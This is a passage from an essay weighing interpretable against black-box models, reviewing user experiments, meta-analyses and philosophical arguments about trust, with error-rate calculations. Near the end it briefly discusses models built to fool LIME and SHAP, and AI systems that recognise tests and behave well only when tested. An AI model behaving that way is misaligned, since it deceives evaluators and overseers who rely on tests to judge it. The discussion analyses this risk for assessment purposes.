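Participants' stated confidence in the model poorly reflected how closely they followed it. Those shown the small formula reported slightly more confidence than those given the large hidden one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their prices were no closer to the model's. In a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, the difference in confidence disappeared. The other main findings were replicated, and the harm on the three-bathroom apartment was somewhat larger, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

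### Was it information overload?

In the third experiment, 999 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model, then revised their prices. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

|final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a model's price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way toward the model's price, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the small formula and people who used the large hidden one. Seeing a formula also did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes this time.

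Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the harm had vanished. One was information overload. Seeing many coefficients might distract people from an apartment's odd layout, but in the third experiment they had already studied the layout. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own price while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. Those who couldn't see the formula tended to guess too low a model price for the odd apartments, because they assumed the model would allow for the layout. These low guesses may have pulled their own prices down towards a sensible figure.

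The fourth experiment separated the two. Its 800 participants used only the two-variable model and didn't have to guess the model's price. Half of them saw a warning when an apartment's layout was unusual. The table gives the participants' average estimates for two apartments that the model overpriced, so lower estimates are better.

| One bedroom, three bathrooms | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
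|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 square feet | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without a warning, showing the formula again did harm, by about 0.35 standard deviations on each apartment. Nobody had guessed the model's price, so anchoring on such a guess can't fully explain the harm. With the warning, the difference between visible and hidden formulas was no longer statistically significant.

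This fits the overload account but doesn't establish it, because the researchers did not measure where people were looking. If overload were the cause, eight coefficients should also distract people more than two, yet the number of variables had no strong effect on how well people corrected the model's mistakes. It did seem to matter on the ordinary apartments, where people who saw all eight coefficients made the largest errors, though the difference was only about 1% of the average price. A visible formula may instead make a high price look justified, since people can see that three bathrooms add $1.05 million, and a warning would help in that case too.

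The experiments support two easy precautions, asking people for their own judgement first and flagging unusual cases. The researchers also suggest hiding the formula until a user asks for it, but they did not test this. A professional valuer might have noticed the three bathrooms without help, and the results may not apply to rule lists or to people who use the same model every day.

### Do people understand interpretable models better?

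While Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared displays of similar linear models, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared two interpretable and two black-box models on two public tasks in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). One was to find Portuguese students at risk of failing, so that a school could give them extra help. The other was to estimate house values in King County, Washington, to decide which homes tax assessors should inspect.

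Bell and colleagues asked participants to predict how a model would classify a student or a house from its profile and, when shown a profile with the model's output, to pick the variable that had contributed most. With 160 observations for each kind of model on each task, they found no statistically significant difference in scores between interpretable models and black boxes. The best scores on both tasks came from people working with black boxes, some of whom also saw SHAP explanations.

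One reason was that people shown a decision tree often named the top variable as the most important, despite detailed instructions from the researchers. Sokol and Vogt warned about this mistake. Bell and colleagues also found that extra information about a model helped only if it didn't confuse people.

Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds are equally easy to understand. The result also seems less surprising given the apartment experiments, in which people were best at predicting the output of the two-variable formula and worst at predicting that of the visible eight-variable formula. An interpretable form seems to help readers only when the model is small.

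Personalising an interpretable model may not help much either. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) prepared 92 EBMs that predicted demand for hired bicycles about equally well but differed in their number of variables, the detail of their curves and their pairwise terms. In an online experiment with 108 people, a program adjusted the model for some users based on their responses. These users ended up with different models, but their insights were not significantly better than those of a control group without personalisation. The study had no black-box group, so it only compares interpretable models with each other.

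### Explanations that persuade

Many earlier experiments had found that people make better decisions when a model's predictions come with explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a common weakness in these experiments. The model was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more would raise their score. In one such study, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the model 87% and the two together 75%, so the best policy would have been to use the model alone.

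Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. They read the same texts as the model. Some saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of words that LIME had picked out, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a person.

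On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when the model showed its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the most influential words. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's chosen answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy for people to spot.

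Faithfulness can't fully account for this, because explanations a person wrote for the reviews did no better overall than LIME's. But those explanations were made to be convincing. The researchers picked a persuasive phrase for each answer and wrote a supporting argument for every option in the logic test, including the wrong ones. A points table contains no such argument for its conclusion. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding persuasive explanations to a black box, but weaker evidence about a model whose whole calculation is visible.

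Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. As intended, people agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Making people doubt a wrong answer doesn't improve their accuracy unless they can also find the right one.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Professionals might do better because they know the subject. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned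 226 participants to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided accuracy when they used a normal model with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not reverse the drop. The explanations, drawn on medical images, showed the fault fairly clearly. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses. The clinicians also had information about each patient's symptoms.

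This is the most worrying result for anyone who expects experts to catch a model's mistakes by looking at its reasons. But the experiment used highlighted images, so viewers had to work out how the model had interpreted the bones. A scoring system with a line such as "over 80: 3 points for heart failure" would make the bias explicit. The experiment doesn't establish whether a busy clinician would object to that line, but the apartment experiments give some reason to doubt it, because the $350,000 per bathroom was just as explicit.

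Explanations sometimes add little to people's accuracy, even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a highlighted image. The gain from adding the highlighted image was not statistically significant.

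### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
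| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better on average with an AI's help than alone, but a typical human-AI team did worse than the better of the two working alone. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, four points below the AI alone. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to listen to the AI. If so, knowing the subject may help people rely on an AI appropriately more than understanding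 the model does.

Results did not differ significantly by whether the AI gave an explanation, whether it displayed its confidence, or the type of participant. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers might give explanations less attention. That goes a little further than their evidence, because studies with and without explanations differed in many other ways, results varied enormously between experiments, and there were too few studies to detect whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and harm with others. The analysis also measured the effect of providing an explanation, not the effect of using an interpretable model.

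### Shen's ladder of model access

Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that being able to run a black box at will is both. He means trust based on evidence, so his claim is about how people can assess whether a model is trustworthy.

He starts by requiring people to say what they trust a model to do. A "trust contract" specifies the cases the model will face, the tasks it must perform and what counts as success. The model's trustworthiness is then

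P(the model fulfils the contract | B)

where B is the available evidence about its behaviour. He calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. For instance, a test on photographs from a new hospital might support the conclusion that the model works there. People get such evidence through different levels of access:

| Level | Access | What a person can find out |
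|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Knows of it, but can run it only in limited ways | What its inputs and outputs look like |
| 2 | Can run it at will | How it performs on any task and dataset |
| 3 | Can also see and understand its workings | What it has learned and how it decides |

The contract concerns only behaviour, and someone at level 2 can observe any behaviour, so level 3 is unnecessary. In support, Shen points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that people with pacemakers gradually stop checking their pulse.

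He also argues that for many real problems, people need to be able to run a model and test it, not just understand it. Programmers test complicated software even after reading the code, and regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work.

The second half of the argument is weakest for the smallest models. Anyone who can read the four-line rule list for Broward County can also run it by hand, so reading it provides level 2 access. Shen concedes that internal knowledge can be enough when the model and the contract are both simple. Running a model isn't enough either, because a tester also needs to know the right answers. For example, tests on the old pneumonia records would have confirmed that patients with asthma rarely died.

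Access to a model also differs from person to person. A company may be able to run its model a million times while a defendant sees only one score. Shen treats trust in the company as a separate problem and recommends giving users more access. Publishing a short formula would give everyone that access.

The apartment experiments support Shen's warning that transparency can make people less likely to correct a model. They don't support the more specific claim he cites them for, that people trust a transparent model too much even when it performs worse, because the visible and hidden models were equally accurate.

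### Rare failures

Shen admits that assessing a model at level 2 can take enormous effort in practice. For example, if a model goes badly wrong in one case in 10,000, testers who draw 3,000 cases at random have a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no failure. To reduce that chance to 5%, they need about 30,000 cases, and somebody has to recognise a bad answer when it appears.

Testers who can run a model at will can choose their cases instead of drawing them at random. For example, a contrastive test that adds a bathroom to an ordinary apartment would show the jump in the predicted price. But such tests can easily miss a failure that depends on several inputs at once, as failures in large neural networks may, so testers need some idea of where to look.

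Reading a model can supply that idea. Shen accepts that interpretability needs less data, works better when requirements are vague and is especially useful for finding faults. One of his examples is an image classifier that recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it. Anyone who knows this can predict, before collecting any photographs of sauce without a spoon, that the classifier will fail on them.

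For their test, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted unusual apartments on which both models made the same large mistake, but their sales data contained none. The coefficients showed that the models overvalued bathrooms, so the researchers invented an apartment with three bathrooms.

Participants who could see the same $350,000 coefficient corrected the price less than those who couldn't. They were trying to price an apartment, whereas the researchers were looking for a weakness in the model. This supports Shen's advice that developers should look for a model's limits and present them to users in plain language, much as lawyers select evidence for a jury. The warning in the fourth experiment similarly told people which apartments needed a second look.

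## When a stronger black box deserves more trust than a weak transparent model

A transparent model can still make mistakes, and seeing how it made them doesn't correct them. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore argue that people should trust whichever model they expect to perform better in practice, whether or not they understand how it works. On this view, a black box that is wrong in 10% of cases deserves more trust than a transparent model that is wrong in 15%.

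The argument for trusting a black box over a transparent model matters only where the black box is more accurate. Rudin writes that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, despite working on many in medicine, criminal justice and finance. The accuracy gap is small on many noisy tabular datasets, but it can be large for images and some physical measurements.

### Trust as expected performance

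Lipton argues that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. But he thinks trust can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model makes mistakes only where people would make them too, they lose nothing by handing over control. If it fails on cases that people find easy, they have a reason to keep supervising it.

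The philosopher Alex John London applied the argument to medicine in 2019, using examples that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Experience and trials justified using both drugs. Treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

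London concludes that hospitals should test AI models as they test other treatments, and that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". He does allow for a simpler model when there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for its lower accuracy.

The pneumonia model's finding that asthma patients rarely died was correct for patients who received the usual care. A hospital could have used the model to find people who were likely to die despite that care, but not to decide who needed it. The remedy would be to validate a model for one decision and use it only for that. This is good advice for any model, but somebody has to notice that the two decisions differ, and in this case the researchers noticed because they could read the rule about asthma.

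Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, call their version of the argument computational reliabilism. They hold that a doctor may reasonably believe an algorithm's result if the algorithm is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They draw on four kinds of evidence:

- **Verification and validation:** comparing the outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
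- **Robustness analysis:** checking whether a result reflects the core features of the model or an accident of how somebody built it.
- **Track record:** earlier successes and failures of similar systems.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of people who know the field.

With enough such evidence, a hospital could rely on a program that calculates chemotherapy doses even though nobody there could follow the calculation.

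Durán and Jongsma object to transparency because a program that explains a black box may be as opaque as the black box itself, and would then need explaining too. The objection is fair for post-hoc explanations, but a rule list needs no second program to explain it. They say little about interpretable models beyond asking whether building them would defeat the purpose of using AI. They also waver on their main claim, that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. They state it in their summary, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

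Durán and Jongsma's standard of reliability is also loose. Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a model could meet their formal definition just by being slightly better than a poor predecessor. One of their footnotes illustrates the danger by calling COMPAS "a highly accurate AI system", although COMPAS was a weak predictor in Broward County.

### Hinton's choice of surgeon

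*All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes a dilemma from the machine learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A cancer patient can choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate, and Hinton asks whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. A ban would result in ten fewer cures for every 100 patients.

Neither surgeon in Hinton's dilemma is transparent, however. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he uses a handwritten number to illustrate that people and neural networks both recognise things without being able to explain how. His dilemma is therefore a good reply to anyone who would ban every opaque decision-maker, since that would rule out human surgeons too, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between a black box and a transparent points table.

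The dilemma also assumes that the AI's 90% cure rate applies to this patient. A real patient would have only the results of earlier operations, perhaps at other hospitals. If the AI's cure rate at her hospital is 50% with probability p and 90% otherwise, her expected chance of a cure is 0.90 − 0.40p, which is below 80% when p exceeds 25%.

Two early replies came from people who work with such software. Vicki Boykis offered a choice between two black-box surgeons with the same 80% cure rate, one running on outdated AI software and the other on Excel lookups. *All Boxes Are Black* interprets this to mean that the real choice will probably be between two badly implemented systems. Peter Wang, chief executive of the software company Anaconda, replied that medicine is already a black box, because anyone who swallows a pill weighs the chance of a cure against that of complications.

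### Adding a person who can overrule the model

Most high-stakes models advise somebody who makes the final decision, so the model's own error rate is only part of the result. For yes-or-no decisions, the final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)r

where e is the model's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the person catches, and r is the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overrules. The first term counts the errors that get through, and the second counts the errors that the person adds.

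Suppose a person reviews a model's outputs and never overrules a correct one. If a black box has an error rate of 10% and the person catches a tenth of its errors, because its reasoning is hidden, the final error rate is 9% (0.10 × 0.9). A transparent model with an error rate of 15% matches this only if the person catches 40% of its errors (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09).

If seeing the formula also leads the person to overrule 2% of the correct outputs, they have to catch 51% of the errors to match the black box's 90 errors per 1,000 cases. The transparent model makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases. The person corrects 77 of them, which leaves 73, and overrules 17 of the 850 correct outputs, which brings the total to 90.

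| Error rate of the transparent model | Errors a person must catch, if r = 0 | Errors a person must catch, if r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 28% |
| 11% | 18% | 34% |
| 12% | 25% | 40% |
| 15% | 40% | 51% |
| 20% | 55% | 63% |
| 30% | 70% | 75% |

When the two models are nearly equal, the transparent one becomes better if its users catch a few more errors. If it makes twice as many errors as the black box, they have to catch more than half of them. The apartment experiments give little reason to expect this, since people who saw the formula were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. Having developers read the model before release is more promising, because repairing a fault lowers the model's error rate, and users don't have to catch the errors that fault would have caused.

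The formula also implies that overruling a model helps only if ed is greater than (1 − e)r, so people have to be more cautious about overruling a more accurate model. For a model with a 15% error rate, a person who wrongly overrules 2% of its correct outputs (r = 0.02) still lowers the error rate if they catch more than about 11% of the errors. For a model with a 1% error rate, the same person would raise the error rate to nearly 2% even if they caught every error.

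If people can easily check each answer, d is close to 1 and opacity matters much less. In an interview with AIhub, a website about AI research, Rudin accepts black boxes where a person can correct or verify the output afterwards, and in areas such as advertising, where mistakes do little damage. Suppose people catch 95% of either model's errors and never overrule a correct output. The final error rate is then 0.5% for the black box and 0.75% for the transparent model, so the black box is still the better choice.

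### Whether doctors and patients will accept the model

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. Doctors may avoid a black box or ignore its advice, and then its extra accuracy doesn't help patients. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even though following it would produce better results. This is most common when users are experts, have seen the algorithm make mistakes, or find it opaque.

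Whether a black box leads to fewer errors than a transparent model can depend on how often people follow it, as an invented example shows. Suppose doctors working alone are wrong in 25% of cases, the transparent model in 15% and the black box in 10%. If doctors follow the transparent model in 90% of cases, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 16%. If they follow the black box in a share u of cases, the overall rate is 0.25 − 0.15u, which is below 16% only if they follow it in more than 60% of cases.

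The size of this effect is uncertain. In the apartment experiments, people did not follow a visible formula significantly more closely than a hidden one. Users also see more mistakes when a transparent model is weak, and seeing mistakes is one cause of aversion.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that even if doctors' preference for interpretable models is only a prejudice, it may give developers a good reason to build such models, because a black box can't help patients if doctors don't use it. Lipton, by contrast, worries that building transparent models to win doctors' trust in the short term might get in the way of improving health care in the long term, and he warns against giving up predictive power as "a concession to institutional biases against new methods". Which concern is more serious depends on whether doctors' attitudes would change after a few years of using an accurate black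 box.

Accuracy may also matter less for some uses than London assumes. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas that they would examine anyway. The second group cared more about understanding why the system had picked an area.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Hatherley and colleagues think that black boxes could substantially benefit medicine, and they reject a blanket preference for either kind of model. London wants trials that measure patients' health, in addition to tests of accuracy. If a hospital randomly assigned doctors to use one model or the other for a particular task, the results would include the effects of doctors' aversion to a model, their misplaced trust in it and their wrongly overruling its advice. The trial could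 therefore show which model leads to better health for patients in that hospital and for that task.

Patients may also want to take part in decisions about their treatment, which a trial of health outcomes doesn't measure. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts that doctors can justifiably use a reliable tool they don't understand, but adds that medicine involves relations between people as well as curing disease. If nobody can follow the reasons for a recommendation, patients can't weigh them.

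Durán and Jongsma answer that the threat to patients' autonomy is a lack of choice, which opacity doesn't cause. A black box could list several suitable treatments with their risks, and the patient could discuss them with a doctor. They also distinguish between believing a prediction and knowing what to do about it. If an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and neither could settle the question from the algorithm's formula. This argument is convincing for choices between treatments, but less so when a model has placed a patient far down a waiting list, because she may reasonably want to know what counted against her.

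### A flaw that reading would have revealed

So far, the calculations have assumed that everyone knows the two error rates. But a black box might have a hidden flaw that raises its error rate to 50% in use. Suppose that the probability of this is p, that nobody oversees either model, and that developers would have found and repaired the same flaw in the transparent model by reading it. The black box's expected error rate is

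0.10(1 − p) + 0.50p = 0.10 + 0.40p

This exceeds the transparent model's 15% once p is greater than 12.5%.

The threshold depends on the assumption that developers who read the transparent model always notice the flaw. If they noticed it only half the time, and an unnoticed flaw raised that model's error rate to 50% too, the threshold would rise to 22%. If they noticed it a quarter of the time, it would rise to 36%. Testing the black box also raises the threshold. If tests found four out of five such flaws and developers could repair them, the transparent model would be the better choice only if the probability of a flaw were above 62.5%.

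A flaw this large is usually easy to detect with relevant test cases. Among 200 local patients, a model with a 10% error rate makes about 20 mistakes, while one with a 50% error rate makes about 100. Reading a model's rules therefore helps most when the test data contain the same fault as the training data, as the old pneumonia records did, or when conditions change after the test.

Expected error also doesn't show how the risk is spread. At the threshold of 12.5%, the hospital is choosing between a guaranteed error rate of 15% and a gamble with a seven-in-eight chance of 10% and a one-in-eight chance of 50%. Both average 15%, but a cautious hospital might prefer the guaranteed rate because it could plan for it. Grote similarly prefers models that people understand reasonably well and that work steadily in different settings to those that "perform miraculously well under certain conditions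 but can go horribly wrong".

His main objection to London is that we can infer less about other hospitals from a successful trial of a model than from one of a drug. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often assume that its results will carry over to ordinary practice. But a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff use a different camera or label their data differently. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it couldn't grade.

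A transparent model would have needed well-lit photographs too. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places, but he argues that it helps people find the clues a model wrongly relies on. For example, some networks for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays had learned to rely on text on the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. Training on larger and more varied data could also reduce such errors, but medical datasets are often small, and privacy rules make them hard to share.

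Grote thinks that regression and decision trees are unlikely to match a deep network where it performs extremely well, so he doesn't recommend replacing a strong image model with a short tree. He prefers a compromise he calls moderate interpretability, which combines a neural network with readable parts. His main example is a network for mammograms that compares a suspicious area with prototypes from earlier cases. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Nobody had compared it with an unrestricted network, so the effect of its readable parts on accuracy is unknown, and Grote says its benefits for doctors still need testing.

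### Where good test results are weak evidence

Comparing an opaque method's results with those of other methods can sometimes establish that it is reliable. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines a case where nobody can check the answer directly. The Event Horizon Telescope combines signals from radio telescopes around the world, but it samples so little of each source that many different images would fit the data. Analysis is also slow, and an image from 2018 observations appeared only in 2024.

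Machine learning could speed this up. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks, and that with those checks astronomers would have little need for an interpretable model. Doboszewski and Elder worry more about the physical simulations that might supply its training data, because astronomers don't fully understand why the simulations fail to match one of the black holes. If every method depended on the same simulations, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

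Other checks are often harder to obtain. Good test results are especially weak evidence in the following situations.

An error rate counts a harmless mistake and a fatal one equally. Suppose the black box makes a catastrophic error once in 10,000 cases and the transparent model never does. If an ordinary error has a harm of 1 and a catastrophic one a harm of c, the average harm per case is 0.10 + 0.0001c for the black box and 0.15 for the transparent model. The transparent model is better if a catastrophic error is more than 500 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Random testing can easily miss failures this rare, so the two accuracy figures might not reveal the problem.

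A company can choose test cases that make its model look good, even without meaning to. In an interview with the media outlet Gulan, Rudin describes a model that its makers claimed was nearly perfect at predicting which embryos would implant successfully. The data included many easy cases that didn't need AI. If a model gets every easy case right and does no better than a coin flip on the rest, its accuracy is still 95% when 90% of the cases are easy. Rudin argues that interpretable models avoid this problem because outsiders can verify them. Outsiders could also expose the problem in a black box by testing it on difficult cases, if the company lets them.

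An ordinary risk model gives the same output for a record whether it comes from a test or a new patient. A more capable system might recognise signs of a test and behave differently. The models built to fool LIME and SHAP did a simple version of this.

More tests of the same kind don't help detect a system that behaves well only in tests. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system is sound, a 9% chance that it has a flaw that tests would reveal, and a 1% chance that it behaves well only in tests. If it passes every test, the second possibility is ruled out, and the probability of the third rises slightly, to about 1.1%. Passing another 10,000 tests would not change that probability. People need other kinds of evidence, such as an understanding of the system's internal workings or tests that the system can't distinguish from normal use.

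This is a strong reason to want interpretability, but a weak transparent model doesn't solve the problem if it can't do the task. A rule list can't write software or hold a conversation, so an organisation that replaces a capable language model with one must leave that work undone or give it to people. That may be the right decision if the risk is serious enough. A small transparent program can still limit the damage a black box does, for example by blocking every payment above a fixed amount, but it covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

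### Rudin's proposals and the duty to explain

Rudin suggests a rule for certain high-stakes decisions that would forbid deploying a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold a black box despite an equally accurate alternative might be guilty of a form of false advertising. The rule would not apply if the black box had an error rate of 10% and the interpretable model 15%, so it is compatible with the argument that trust should follow performance. It would matter for products like COMPAS, where a short rule list did just as well.

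Regulators would have to define "equally well" by choosing a margin and specifying the patients or borrowers on whom the models must be compared. If a lead of 0.001 in AUC were enough to exempt a black box, companies could escape the rule with a difference smaller than the variation between test samples. Somebody would also have to build the interpretable model. Rudin suggests paying its developers a lump sum and releasing it to the public, which she thinks would appeal to academics and charitable foundations. She admits that if regulators applied the rule too broadly, companies might withdraw from areas where machine learning could benefit society.

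Her second, weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. A hospital could then see that the black box had an error rate of 10% instead of 15%, and decide whether the difference was worth the loss of transparency. Companies would also have to try building an interpretable model, which many never do.

A company that wants to sell its black box has little reason to build a good interpretable model for comparison. It could report the result of an old tree-growing program and leave out better methods. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics can check the figures only if they have access to the data. The comparison would be more useful if it also covered important subgroups, tests at new sites and the decisions people made with each model, because the model's errors are only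 one source of error in those decisions.

Rudin cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a law that requires an explanation without requiring an interpretable model. The article she quotes gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. She notes that it isn't clear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. If it doesn't, a company could comply by giving a post-hoc explanation that misdescribes how its model reached the decision.

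Lipton suggests a more demanding standard, that an explanation should make clear, falsifiable claims and that there should be a way to change the decision if those claims are false. A published rule list makes this easy. If it predicts a new charge because a defendant has more than three prior offences, and the court record contains only two, the defendant can point out the mistake and ask for a new prediction. Being able to challenge a prediction is a benefit even if the list is less accurate than a black box, but the formula for final error includes this benefit only to the extent that challenges catch mistakes.
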